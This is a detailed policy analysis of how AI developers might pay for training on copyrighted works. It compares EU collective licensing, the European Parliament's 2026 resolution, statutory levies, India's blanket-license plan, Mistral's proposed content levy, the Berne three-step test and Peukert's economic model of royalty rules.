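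Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) calls extended licensing potentially the most balanced compromise but lists several obstacles, including that a national law cannot override the EU's mining exception. Under that exception, developers can train on a photographer's pictures for free unless she opts out of mining. An extended license would therefore apply only to photographers who had already opted out, and it would let developers use their pictures unless they opted out a second time.

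Territory is another obstacle, because a developer that wanted to train on works from across Europe might need 27 national licenses. A license to copy works for training would not cover a chatbot that repeats a memorized song, and extending it to outputs would take much more control away from non-members. A developer that has already signed a contract with a publisher could pay twice for the same articles.

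In November 2024, Spain's government published a draft royal decree for extended collective licenses tailored to generative AI, the first attempt in the EU. It withdrew the draft two months later after strong opposition from authors' organizations. The opt-out rule was part of the difficulty. Developers would have had ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out, but the draft did not explain how they could do this with a model already on the market. Removing one work's influence from a model's weights is very hard without retraining the model.

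Authors' groups defeated the decree, although its purpose was to get authors paid. According to the Kluwer post, an EU Council questionnaire found that even CMOs preferred extended licensing. But CMOs and authors have different interests here. Extended licensing lets a CMO license more works, while an author who wants no AI company to use her work has to find out about the license and opt out.

### What the European Parliament asked for

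On March 10, 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The resolution does not change the law but is a request to the European Commission, which can propose legislation. Its drafter, the German conservative Axel Voss, also helped to create the 2019 directive. In the explanatory statement to Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), he complained that neither side of the market was providing workable solutions.

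The European Parliament (2026) wanted the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licenses sector by sector, in consultation with CMOs and with support from the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), as a quick way to get a market working. It wanted individual creators and small firms to have access to these licenses, and developers to respect a refusal. For the press, it also wanted developers to get express consent before using articles in retrieval, and it suggested presuming that a CMO represents publishers for AI uses unless they choose to license individually. As with an extended license, this would be voluntary in the sense that publishers would be included by default but could leave.

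Parliament also opposed letting developers buy a global license for training at a flat rate. It held that prices should reflect the value of the works and be negotiated in good faith, and that rightsholders must remain free to refuse a license. It did not reject a levy by name, but a charge set by law would be hard to reconcile with those principles.

Parliament was nevertheless open to payments that nobody has negotiated. It asked the Commission to look for a way to compensate rightsholders immediately for past uses where no licensing market could yet develop. It also asked the Commission to consider requiring AI providers to compensate news outlets when the providers demonstrably divert readers and revenue from them.

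The text had changed since Voss's first draft of June 2025. According to *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, that draft argued at length that the mining exception did not cover generative AI training, then proposed a replacement with much the same structure. Open Future reads the adopted version as a grudging acceptance that the exception applies. The adopted version also opposes a flat-rate license, which was another significant change.

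The first of these readings is open to dispute. Parliament noted only "ambiguities" in how the directive applies to training and asked for quick clarification. GESAC cites the same resolution to support its view that current law is insufficient, and it still questions whether the exception applies to training.

### Why would a developer sign?

Open Future's main criticism is that Parliament misunderstood why collective licenses are so rare. European law already lets rightsholders negotiate together, but they lack bargaining power because developers run little legal risk when they train on publicly available works without a license. By Open Future's count, Parliament recommended voluntary collective licensing about four times without designing it or explaining how it would strengthen rightsholders' position. Greater transparency could help by making infringement easier to see, but Parliament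 did not make that connection explicit.

The criticism is strong for training under the mining exception, and would be even stronger if the Court of Justice followed Szpunar. It is weaker for retrieval and for works whose owners have opted out. GEMA's court victories in Munich have also raised the risk for music services in Germany.

In *Sharing the Value of AI training* (November 2026), the think tank Open Future argues that even a licensing market that worked well could not cover most of the material used in training. It proposes a compulsory charge on AI companies' revenue instead.

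GESAC's submission to the Commission in June 2026 is the CMOs' fullest answer to the question of incentives, though it was not a direct reply. GESAC agrees that voluntary frameworks have proved insufficient. It proposes that legislators make refusing to sign more expensive through a rebuttable presumption of use, which Parliament also endorsed. Today a songwriter who sues has to prove that a developer used her songs, but the developer holds the evidence. Under the presumption, if the developer refused to cooperate with CMOs or to give detailed information about its data, a court would assume that it had used the songs unless it proved otherwise. Parliament would also make a losing developer pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs.

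The presumption would solve the problem of proving that a developer copied a song, but a court would still have to decide whether the copying was lawful, and under the mining exception it often would be. GESAC therefore wants the presumption to cover retrieval and memorization as well as training. It also asks legislators to apply EU copyright law to every AI service available in the EU, wherever the training took place. With those changes, developers could no longer avoid EU copyright law by training abroad, and a license would start to look cheap compared with the risk of a lawsuit. The changes would also give CMOs a great deal of leverage, including over small developers that cannot document every source.

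GESAC also wants broadcasters, streaming platforms and venues that play AI-generated music to pay royalties to human authors, even where nobody can recognize a particular song in the output. GESAC cites forecasts that AI could cost music creators in several European countries 27% or 28% of their revenue by 2028 or 2030. The societies have a stake in these figures, and at least two of the studies come from their side, but the forecasts explain why CMOs want to charge for more than training.

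### What the Commission has done

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), its formal reply to Parliament, is sympathetic but makes few specific promises.

| Parliament's request | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Help set up voluntary collective licenses by sector | It will explore new measures to make licensing easier, for both individual and collective licenses |
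| Presume use where developers are not transparent | It will explore whether rightsholders need further ways to get information, and how to strengthen their position in enforcement |
| Let the EUIPO manage a list of opt-outs | It is finishing a study of a registry that would recognize works by their digital fingerprints |
| Require consent for the use of news in retrieval | It will evaluate whether current law limits the harm to publishers, and points to the pending case against Google |
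| Find a way to pay for past uses | It does not address past uses |
| Apply EU copyright law wherever the training took place | It gives no answer |

Providers of general-purpose AI models must already publish a summary of their training content, including the 10% of web domains that supplied the most material. Smaller firms can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is less. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A CMO can use the list to see that a developer crawled a lyrics site, but not which songs ended up in the training data. Parliament had wanted an itemized list of every protected work.

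From May 13 to June 25, 2026, the Commission held a call for evidence on changing copyright law, partly to make licensing between rightsholders and AI providers easier (Europalov 2026). The possible measures included mediation and arbitration. GESAC objected that mediation would only delay payment unless the law first made clear what developers owe. The Nordic experience supports that objection, because mediation there helped schools and CMOs that agreed schools had to pay.

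A more detailed consultation ran from September 29 to November 3, according to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, and closed on the day Szpunar delivered his opinion. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission may propose legislation in early 2027. The Greek copyright office expects a proposal sometime in 2027, according to OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026).

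## How would a statutory license or levy on AI work?

Legislators who conclude that developers will not sign voluntary licenses can impose a charge by law. European countries have done something similar for home copying since the 1960s. People may copy music and films for themselves, and the price of copying equipment includes a charge that goes to rightsholders, because nobody can count the copies or bill every household.

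### The private copying levy

A 2001 EU directive lets member states permit private copying if rightsholders receive fair compensation. In principle, the person who makes the copy should pay. But private users are hard to identify, and a single copy may do too little harm to justify a charge. In a 2010 case about Spain's levy, the EU's Court of Justice therefore let states collect from the companies that supply copying equipment to the public (Senftleben 2025, *Win-Win*). Manufacturers and importers pay the levy and recover it from their customers.

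Private copying levies commonly cover smartphones, computers and tablets, and some countries have removed CDs and DVDs from the list. The rates are based on market research into what people copy, according to BIEM's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026). The body that sets them varies by country. In France it is a commission of rightsholders, manufacturers and consumers, and in Canada it is the Copyright Board, a public body.

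Private copying levies yielded €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, according to OPI's *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026). They yielded €1.046 billion in 2018, of which authors received €367 million, according to CISAC's *New Private Copying Global Study shows potential for better remuneration of rightsholders* (2020). Euro area prices rose by more than a fifth between those years, so the revenue lost about a sixth of its purchasing power. CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) estimates that the levies cost €3.19 per person for a family of four with many devices and €1.14 per person for an elderly couple. These estimates come from the CMOs that collect the money, but few people would notice the cost even if it were twice as high.

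A levy keeps its value only if legislators keep extending it to new devices. The American levy dates from a 1992 law on home audio recording and covers only certain recording technologies. Canada still charges a levy on blank audio media, but a 2004 court decision kept it from covering devices with built-in memory. Japan's levy still operates, but it omits smartphones, tablets and PCs, and revenue has fallen sharply. CISAC estimates that adding them could raise Japan's revenue to as much as €212.7 million. Rates are also subject to political pressure. Paraguay's government halved the payments on imported devices in 2024 and restored them in 2025 after opposition.

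Levies have been harder to apply to cloud storage, because a company can store a customer's copies without selling her a device. The Court of Justice held that private copying can include copies in the cloud but left each country to decide how to compensate for them. The Netherlands adds a surcharge to PCs, phones and tablets that reflects how much their owners use the cloud, rather than charging the cloud companies. In March 2026 the courts were still considering whether songs that streaming subscribers save for offline listening count as private copies.

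The private copying levy is an encouraging precedent for AI because it works without anyone knowing which works people copied. But EU law ties fair compensation to the harm that copying does to rightsholders, and a household that copies an album does very little harm. Rightsholders say that AI developers are taking over their markets, and if they are right, a charge of a few euros per person would be far too little to compensate them.

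### What could the charge depend on?

A percentage of revenue is the easiest charge to collect, because companies already keep accounts. It also grows with sales, whatever form AI products take. But revenue has little to do with copying. A company that licensed every book it trained on would pay the same rate as one that scraped the web, unless the law gave it a discount. Developers that give their models away, as Meta did with Llama, may have no AI revenue to charge. And when Google shows an AI summary above a page of search advertisements, someone has to decide how much of the advertising income the AI earned.

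Charging for training runs, for instance by the token, comes closest to the act that copyright law regulates. However, the developer has to pay before it has sold anything, and for failed models as well as successful ones. It can also avoid the charge by training in another country. Computing power is easier to observe than tokens but a worse measure of copying, since a developer can run the same books through a model twice or spend much of its computing power on material the model generated itself.

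A charge on usage, such as a fee per prompt, would depend on how much customers use the system. But it would charge the same for a question about a tax form as for a request for a short story, and it would not cover people who download a model and run it on their own computers. It could also become as outdated as the levy on blank tapes. A fee of a tenth of a cent per prompt is trivial for someone who types one question at a time, but it would add $5 to a task that takes an AI agent 5,000 prompts.

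A charge on outputs, meaning the songs, pictures and stories a system produces, is closest to the harm authors fear, that AI work will replace theirs. But it is hard to decide which outputs count, because most of what chatbots write falls between a poem, which surely counts, and a spreadsheet formula, which surely doesn't, and only the developer sees all of the outputs.

Legislators can combine these bases. In a paper from Southampton, researchers propose a "creative sovereignty levy" on both training and heavy use. The charge on use would still reach a developer that trained abroad, but the authorities would have to measure both training and use and decide how much use is heavy.

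### India's blanket license

India's government has published a detailed plan for a statutory license. Its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade set up a committee on AI and copyright in April 2025, and released the first part of the committee's working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment*, on December 8. It covers only training and leaves questions about outputs to a second part. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* describes the scheme, which would work like this:

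1. The law gives every developer a license to train on any copyrighted work that it can lawfully access. Rightsholders cannot withhold their works.
2. The developer owes nothing until it earns money from a system that it trained on such works.
3. It then pays a percentage of the system's global revenue. A committee that the government appoints sets the rate, and the courts can review it.
4. A new nonprofit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), collects the money. Its members are copyright societies and other CMOs, one for each class of works.
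5. CRCAT distributes the royalties, including to rightsholders who belong to no CMO, as long as they have registered their works for this purpose.

The obligation would also apply to systems that developers have already trained and are earning money from. Because the license would cover only "lawfully accessed" works, a developer could not rely on it to use pirate copies. A newspaper with a paywall could presumably still sell access to its archive, but it could no longer sell permission to train on articles that a developer had obtained lawfully.

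The committee rejected two simpler options, a free exception for text and data mining, which the technology industry wanted, and voluntary licensing, which the content industry wanted, according to EU IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). It thought that voluntary licensing would be too expensive at this scale and that broad exceptions for commercial use would leave creators unpaid. A single license would also give start-ups access to the same works as large companies, and *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (Reddy, 2026) identifies helping start-ups compete on equal terms as one of the plan's aims.

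Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had a seat on the committee and dissented. It said forced royalties would amount to a "tax on innovation", according to LexisNexis. It wanted a mining exception for both commercial and noncommercial training, provided the developer had lawful access and acted in good faith. Rightsholders could opt out with a machine-readable notice on the open web or through contract terms elsewhere. The committee replied that small creators may not have the means to enforce such an opt-out. It proposed a rule that was meant to get authors paid but did not let them refuse.

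Charging a share of global revenue is harder to defend. If 20 countries each charged 2% of a developer's global revenue, the developer would owe 40% of that revenue. If each charged 2% of only the revenue earned within its borders, the developer would owe at most 2%. India could argue for basing the charge on global revenue because a model trained on Indian works earns money everywhere, but other countries could say the same about their own works.

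The plan has since lost momentum. On July 24, 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles by the news agency ANI while ANI's lawsuit continues. Justice Amit Bansal found that OpenAI's training on the articles was fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use, though the finding is provisional and limited to the facts of ANI's case. He also wrote that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licenses from many sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. A statutory license that covers all works at once would avoid the expense of getting those licenses separately. But if Indian courts go on to hold that training requires no license, the statutory license will give developers nothing new, and its royalties will look more like a tax.

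The second part of the working paper was due by February 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026), the committee had still not prepared it as of October 4.

### Charging when the model reaches the market

Senftleben would restrict training less than India would. He would let developers train freely and charge them for offering systems whose outputs compete with human work. His *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023) contains an early version of the idea.

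Senftleben bases his draft rule on the payments that broadcasters make for playing records. Under an international treaty and an EU directive, performers and record producers have a right to one fair payment, which they share, when a radio station plays their records. The draft rule would require the provider of a generative AI system to pay if the system's literary and artistic output could substitute for the work of human authors. The money would go to the social and cultural funds of collective management organizations (CMOs).

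To decide which systems the rule covers, Senftleben suggests asking whether copyright would protect the output if a person had made it. The test looks at what a system can do, so nobody would have to apply it to each output. The provider of a chatbot that writes stories would owe the levy, but the provider of a program that forecasts electricity demand would not. Senftleben would accept a payment set as a share of subscription and advertising income or of turnover, and would also consider a charge based on the number of prompts or works generated. If the levy were a share of income, the authorities would not need to count outputs.

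Senftleben also wants the levy to make AI content more expensive. Companies could not offer free tools unless they paid the levy themselves, and legislators could in theory set it high enough to offset the lower cost of producing with AI. Such a levy would have to be much larger than one meant to compensate authors for training. Users, including writers and musicians who work with AI, would bear some of the cost.

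Most AI outputs reproduce nobody's protected expression, so authors seem to have no legal claim on them. Senftleben offers two answers to this difficulty. One builds on the *domaine public payant*, under which users of works whose copyright has expired pay a charge that supports living authors. The German government included a version in its proposals for the 1965 copyright act, but legislators dropped it. In 1990 the German scholar Adolf Dietz argued that living authors as a community should hold such a right. The other answer treats the levy as delayed payment for training. The private copying levy already separates the act that justifies payment from the act that triggers it, since an importer pays before anyone has copied a song.

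The second answer seems sounder, because a system can imitate human work only if its developer trained it, directly or indirectly, on human works. But it also brings back the question of whether training needs a license. If a court agreed with Bonadio that training copies nothing, the levy would have to be justified by the community of authors instead.

Pamela Samuelson expects collective schemes to have high administrative costs and to pay individual authors very little. She also fears that a separate scheme in every country could make generative AI too expensive to develop, especially for smaller companies. Senftleben replies to this last point that developers would pay only where they sell. A company that earns money in five countries can afford to share some of it in all five. His reply works if each country charges a share of local revenue, but not if several copy India and charge a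 share of global revenue.

A levy on the AI systems offered in a country also reaches developers that trained them abroad. Training abroad has been a serious problem in court. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben, 2026) points out that a lawsuit over training may fail from the outset if the developer trained in the United States or China, even if people in other countries can use the system. The paper adds that EU law does not yet regulate outputs, so a single member state could introduce the levy.

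Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia would charge developers at the training stage. Their proposal, as Senftleben summarizes it, is a copyright exception that would let developers train commercial generative AI on protected works. Authors could no longer prohibit this, but they would have a right to fair remuneration. Geiger and Iaia argue from fundamental rights that this protects authors' interest in being paid without sacrificing developers' interest in building better systems. The exception would replace the EU's opt-out, which they regard as too burdensome. Giancarlo Frosio, another copyright scholar, also thinks developers should pay for training, and would have CMOs manage the revenue.

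The two approaches differ mainly in when the developer pays. Suppose a start-up trains a model on a million books in 2027 and begins to sell it in 2029. Geiger and Iaia would make payment a condition of training, so the start-up would owe money in 2027. Under Senftleben's levy it would owe nothing until 2029, and if the product never reached the market, authors would get nothing. Senftleben thinks his levy can replace the other schemes because it collects the same payment later. That is largely right for developers that sell in Europe, but a company that trains in Europe and sells only elsewhere would pay under Geiger and Iaia's scheme and not under his.

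### What Mistral offers, and what it wants

Some developers would accept a levy if it came with legal protection. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, proposed one in the *Financial Times* in March 2026. He argued in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe* that European developers are at a disadvantage because American and Chinese rivals train under permissive copyright rules, and that the EU's opt-out has "proven unworkable in practice".

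In its policy playbook, Mistral AI proposes that every commercial provider placing AI models on the European market pay a share of its revenue, wherever the provider is based. The money would go into a centralized European fund for new content and the cultural sector. In return, the law would shield providers from liability for training on material accessible on the web. Developers and rightsholders could still sign licenses, particularly for uses beyond training.

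The playbook gives no rate. Mistral's head of external affairs suggested 1.0% to 1.5% of revenue, according to AFP, while Torregano (2026), in *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*, reported 3% to 5%. To match the €1.06 billion that the private copying levy raises worldwide, AI companies would need €71 billion to €106 billion in chargeable revenue at the lower range of rates, or €21 billion to €35 billion at the higher range.

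A levy may be worth more to developers than it would cost them. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost $1.5 billion, as much as a 1.5% levy on $100 billion of revenue. India's license covers works that a developer has lawfully accessed, but Mistral's shield would cover anything accessible on the web, including works on pirate sites. Unless legislators narrowed the wording, the levy could excuse the conduct that has so far cost a developer the most. Mistral's interest in the shield goes beyond general legal certainty. A month before the op-ed, the French news site Mediapart accused it of training on *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. The company told AFP that it respects opt-outs, but that popular works appear in so many places online that they are difficult to exclude completely.

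The French music CMO Sacem cautiously welcomed the proposal, while producers called for voluntary licenses instead, according to Torregano. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* points out that the fund would not pay individual creators for the use of their work. A novelist whose books helped train a model might receive money only if the fund later supported one of her projects. The proposal came days after the European Parliament rejected a flat-rate global license for training.

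Open Future, a think tank that approaches the question from the public's side rather than the developers', also proposes a compulsory charge on AI companies' revenue. Its agreement with a developer on that base suggests that revenue is the practical choice, though the two could still disagree about the rate and about how much legal protection developers should get for paying.

### Losing the right to refuse

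The European Writers' Council, which represents writers' organizations, objects that a statutory license takes away an author's right to refuse. Some novelists may not want to help build a machine that competes with them, whatever the pay. Others would agree at the right price but could not hold out for it under a statutory license. The license also weakens the bargaining position of the sellers that have done best so far. News Corp could negotiate more than $250 million from OpenAI partly because it could refuse, and a government-set rate might bring it much less.

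Supporters reply that most authors have only a nominal right to refuse. American judges have allowed training on books without permission, and in Europe an author has to opt out in a form that machines can read, on every site where her work appears. Opting out does not affect copies that developers already have, and some crawlers ignore it. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* cites a report by Cloudflare that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to get around publishers' instructions. India's committee made a similar argument against Nasscom. Supporters conclude that authors would give up a right they can rarely use in return for money they could not otherwise get. Geiger (2025) likewise argues that developers should pay for works even when they are free to use them without permission.

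The reply is convincing about money but weaker about authors' right to refuse. That right is hard to enforce now but could become easier to enforce, for example if developers honor the common opt-out signal that several of them accepted in November 2026. A statutory license would end that possibility. A royalty also would not address the objection of authors who oppose AI training on principle.

But a levy does not have to come with a license. Legislators could keep the EU's opt-out and charge developers for everything else they use, or for the systems they sell. Senftleben would free developers from having to observe opt-outs because he wants as few restrictions on training as possible, but his levy would also work with opt-outs in place. The writers' objection applies fully to India's plan and to Geiger and Iaia's. It applies to Mistral's to the extent that the shield overrides opt-outs,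 as its wording suggests.

### Would the Berne Convention allow it?

The other main objection is that a license this broad would break an international treaty. The Berne Convention, which protects authors' rights across borders, allows countries to make exceptions to an author's control over copying only if they pass the three-step test: the exception must be limited to certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, contains a similar test, and an EU directive repeats it, so European courts can apply it.

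The Berne Convention has separate clauses that allow compulsory licenses for broadcasting and for recording songs, but neither clause covers AI training. A compulsory license for training would therefore have to pass the convention's three-step test.

**Certain special cases.** An exception must be clearly defined and narrow. The only formal decision so far on the TRIPS version of the test came in 2000, when a WTO panel ruled against an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. One reason was that the law covered most bars and restaurants. A license that lets every developer train on every lawfully accessed work could also be criticized as too broad. Its defenders can answer that it covers only training and does not let anyone publish or sell the works. That makes it well defined but not narrow, since it would include every kind of work and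 every commercial model. A license limited to particular kinds of works would have a better chance of meeting this requirement.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step, which asks whether a use conflicts with normal exploitation of the work. Scholars writing for Wolters Kluwer treat this step as a strict requirement. They cite the World Intellectual Property Organization's guide to the convention, which states that a use that conflicts with normal exploitation "is not permitted at all". If they are right, a levy cannot save an exception that fails this step, because payment counts only at the third.

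They find conflicts in three markets. First, rightsholders already sell licenses for training, and an exception takes those sales away. Second, some outputs closely resemble a protected work and replace it directly. The third conflict, which they call functional substitution at scale, arises when AI output that copies no particular work serves readers or listeners equally well and appears in such quantities that demand for human work falls. They point to Amazon, which limited how many books people could publish through its Kindle service after a surge in AI-generated titles.

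The more licenses rightsholders sell, the stronger the argument that selling them is normal exploitation and that a statutory license would conflict with it. If a government waits to see whether a voluntary market develops, as Britain has chosen to do, even a modest market may make a statutory license harder to justify.

The third conflict depends on whether effects in the market for finished works can count against an exception that covers only training. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* argues that the mining exceptions cover only the use of works as input, and that competition with human authors comes later, from the outputs. The scholars who apply the test more strictly concede that the point is contested.

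Geiger argues that payment matters at the second step. He reads the test in light of human rights and argues that a right to remuneration helps an exception pass, citing a 2008 declaration by copyright scholars who favored a more balanced interpretation. His argument is plausible for the licensing market, since a royalty can replace a lost training fee. It is much less plausible for functional substitution, because a royalty of 1% or 2% would not replace what authors lost if AI-generated books took over their genre.

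**Legitimate interests.** The third step asks whether the exception does unreasonable harm, and both sides agree that payment matters here. The conference that added the test to the convention in 1967 discussed photocopying as an example. Making a very large number of copies would conflict with normal exploitation. A company that made a fairly large number for its own use might be allowed to if it paid fair compensation, and someone who made a few copies for private or scientific use might not have to pay. The Wolters Kluwer scholars arrive at a similar scale for AI:

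| Kind of training | What the test would require |
|---|---|
| Noncommercial research, or training with verifiable safeguards that keep outputs from replacing the originals | Nothing, so training can go ahead freely |
| Commercial training whose outputs are at least moderately different from the originals | A levy that reflects the verifiable effect on the market |
| Training on datasets made for AI training, or training that leads to close substitutes competing at scale | The rightsholder's permission |

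They put most commercial training in the middle row, so on their reading a levy is necessary as well as permissible. But the scale is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The same chatbot can help a chemist with research, write a product description and produce a romance novel close enough to existing ones to compete with them. A legislator would have to decide which of these uses determines the model's place in the table, or require developers to control outputs closely enough to prevent competing novels.

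India's plan would be vulnerable on this reading because it gives every commercial developer the same license for a percentage of revenue, whatever the effect on authors. Limiting the license to lawfully accessed works makes the plan less vulnerable, since a company that sells curated datasets could keep them private and charge for access. The registration requirement could also be a problem, because the convention does not let countries make authors' rights depend on formalities. The Wolters Kluwer scholars think the EU's opt-out breaks this rule. An Indian novelist who has to register her books before CRCAT will pay her could make a similar complaint, though the convention mainly protects foreign authors.

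Individual authors cannot enforce TRIPS at the WTO. Another member state would have to bring the case, which makes a quick challenge to India unlikely. The risk is more immediate in the EU, because national judges can refuse to apply an exception that fails the test.

The test restricts exceptions, however, and a levy by itself is not an exception. A country could charge developers a share of revenue without having to pass the test if it left authors' rights as they are. In the EU, such a levy could even help the existing mining exception pass the third step by compensating authors who have not opted out. But developers would not get in return any new protection from liability, the part of the bargain that Mistral wants most.

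## Which model do economists' calculations favor?

Economists compare payment models by adding up their effects on AI users, AI companies and creators. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert 2025), written for the European Parliament, compares four rules this way and finds that a statutory license does best. The other three are a licensing market, in which developers need each rightsholder's permission; an exception that lets developers train for free; and an exception with an opt-out, which is close to current EU law. Two newer economic models include market features that Peukert leaves out, and both give reasons to doubt that payment would work as its supporters expect.

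### How the calculation works

Peukert starts from the value of AI to its users, which in his model varies only with the training material. AI is worth more when developers can train on most existing works (the stock) and when enough new works appear (the flow) to replace material that has gone out of date:

A = σ^γ × D_s × μ^m

A is the most that any user would pay for AI. D_s is the stock of works, and σ is the share of it that developers may use. The exponent γ sets how much the missing works matter. The freshness ratio μ is the flow of new works, D_f, divided by the flow needed to keep the stock current, λ × D_s, where λ is the share of the stock that goes out of date each period. The ratio never exceeds 1, and the exponent m sets how much a shortfall matters.

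With his values, γ = 2.88 and m = 0.5, closing off 2% of the stock lowers A by about 6%. If creators supply only 79% of the new works needed, A falls by about 11%.

The next step is the market. Users buy a quantity Q at the price p = A − BQ, where B sets how far the price must fall to attract more of them. The letter κ stands for competition among AI companies, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean more competition. Creators receive a royalty r, a share of the companies' sales. The price and the sales S are then:

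p = A(1 − κ) / (1 − κr)

S = p × Q

A collecting body keeps a share τ of the royalties to cover its own costs, so the net pool for creators is:

F = (1 − τ)rS

Producing a flow D_f of new works costs φ × D_f^ψ, where φ is the cost of a work and ψ sets how quickly costs rise as creators make more. Creators would make some works even without royalties, so the pool only has to pay for the additional works needed to keep the stock current. The best statutory royalty is the lowest one that raises this sum, because a higher one would make AI more expensive without making it better.

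### Who bears the cost of a royalty?

Take A = 100, B = 1, κ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, and raise the royalty from zero to 10% of sales.

| | No royalty | 10% royalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 10.99 | +0.99 |
| Quantity sold | 90 | 89.01 | −0.99 |
| Sales | 900 | 978 | +78 |
| Users' surplus (what AI is worth to them beyond what they pay) | 4,050 | 3,961 | −89 |
| AI company's income after the royalty | 900 | 880 | −20 |
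| Gross royalty pool | 0 | 98 | +98 |

Users lose 89 and the company loses 20, so users bear about four fifths of the cost. Together they lose about 10 more than the pool collects, because the higher price drives some users away. The collecting body then keeps 10, and creators receive 88.

This split depends on the pricing formula, which is open to question. If a company spends nothing extra on each additional user, a 10% royalty on sales would not change its most profitable price, because the price that maximizes its revenue also maximizes the remaining 90%. Under Peukert's formula, the price rises anyway. His result is more plausible for companies that compete hard and pay for the computing power behind every answer. A company that charges $10 and spends $9 on each user would lose its entire margin to a 10% royalty, so it would have to charge more. A royalty should therefore fall mostly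 on users where AI companies earn thin margins, and more on profits where margins are high.

If he is right, a European royalty would mainly move money from European users to European creators, and the American companies that dominate the market would contribute little.

### What the four rules are worth

To estimate the total annual benefit of each rule in dollars, Peukert used an experiment in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis offered Americans money to give up AI. Brynjolfsson and Collis estimated that AI was worth about $97 billion a year more to American users than they paid for it. Peukert set κ at 0.988, which represents strong competition, so that American AI sales without a royalty would match the roughly $2.25 billion he derived from OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

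| Rule | Total benefit | Users' surplus | Creators' income after the cost of extra works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory license | $98.8 billion | $96.7 billion | about $3 million |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | $54.9 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Exception | $79.8 billion | nearly all of the total | no royalties |
| Exception with opt-out | $73.9 billion | nearly all of the total | no royalties |

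The statutory license ranks first because users gain so much from it. Creators receive about $2.2 billion in royalties, spend almost all of it on making the extra works, and have about $3 million left between them. In the licensing market they keep $32.2 billion. Peukert intends this result, since the license is meant to pay creators only enough to keep them working. But the ranking depends on counting a dollar for users the same as a dollar for creators. A legislator who thought a creator's dollar was worth at least $1.44 of a user's would prefer the licensing market.

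He calls the statutory royalty modest, but his figures imply that it equals about half of AI companies' sales. GEMA asks for 30%, and the rates reported for Mistral's levy range from 1% to 5%. In the licensing market, the royalty is more than 95% of sales. AI companies could survive that royalty only because people in the experiment valued AI at far more than they paid, so prices could rise a lot before many users left.

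The licensing market does worse in this calculation because its high royalties make AI expensive, not because developers cannot reach millions of owners and end up with patchy training data, which is the usual complaint about such markets. Peukert used LAION-5B, the public image dataset, to model rightsholders' willingness to take part. About 7 in 10,000 had opted in there without being paid, and under his formula a 5% royalty would persuade almost all rightsholders. His licensing market resembles one very large CMO with strong bargaining power more than the individual contracts that publishers have signed so far.

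### Which assumptions decide the ranking?

Peukert warns that "the numerical results are not policy advice" and presents them as illustrations of how his model works. He also published an online version in which anyone can change the numbers. Still, in his recommendations he cites the $14 billion gap between the statutory license and the licensing market as a reason to choose the statutory license.

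The case for paying anything depends on Peukert's assumption that without royalties creators will produce 21.4% fewer new works, a figure from a study of the photography site Unsplash. With m at 0.5, this shortfall reduces the total benefit by the same 21.4%, from about $101.5 billion to the $79.8 billion in the table. If creators kept producing as before, free training would do better than the statutory license, because it involves no royalty or overhead.

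The cost of the extra works is even less certain. The $2.2 billion is close to the product of four numbers in the appendix: a stock of 404, the 1.5% of it that goes out of date each month, the 21.4% shortfall, and a cost of $1.64 per work that comes from an estimate for songs. The 404 is the dollar value of A reused as the size of the stock, not a count of works. The true cost of sustaining the world's supply of books, news and pictures could be many times higher or lower, and the right royalty would change with it.

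The penalty for opt-outs looks too large. About 2 in 100 rightsholders in LAION-5B had opted out, and with γ at 2.88 their absence lowers the value of AI by about 6%. Peukert himself cites evidence that each additional batch of data improves a model less than the one before, which suggests that losing 2% of their material would have little effect on developers. He defends the high γ by arguing that opt-outs are concentrated among certain owners, such as stock photography sites, so the remaining works are less representative.

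He also holds progress in algorithms fixed, so AI can improve only through better data. He thinks that letting royalties affect this progress would change the ranking only if they slowed innovation severely. The totals also appear to subtract the collecting body's overhead twice, once from creators' payments and once as a separate item. Subtracting it once would narrow the statutory license's lead over the licensing market from $14.2 billion to about $10.6 billion but leave the ranking unchanged.

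A more reliable result is that setting the royalty too low does much more damage than setting it too high, because a low royalty leaves new works unfunded and makes AI less useful to everybody. With his numbers, a royalty one percentage point too low costs more than $700 million a year, compared with about $12 million for one that is a point too high. Within the model, it is therefore better to err on the high side, but this assumes that creators produce more when they are paid more.

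### Do creators produce less when AI trains on their work?

The direct evidence comes from four studies of image sites, which Peukert summarizes:

- Lin found that output fell by 21% on an art platform that used its members' work for training, while output on a comparison platform stayed stable.
- Peukert and four coauthors studied Unsplash, which released pictures for commercial AI use. Uploads fell by about 20%, and the new pictures were less original and less varied.
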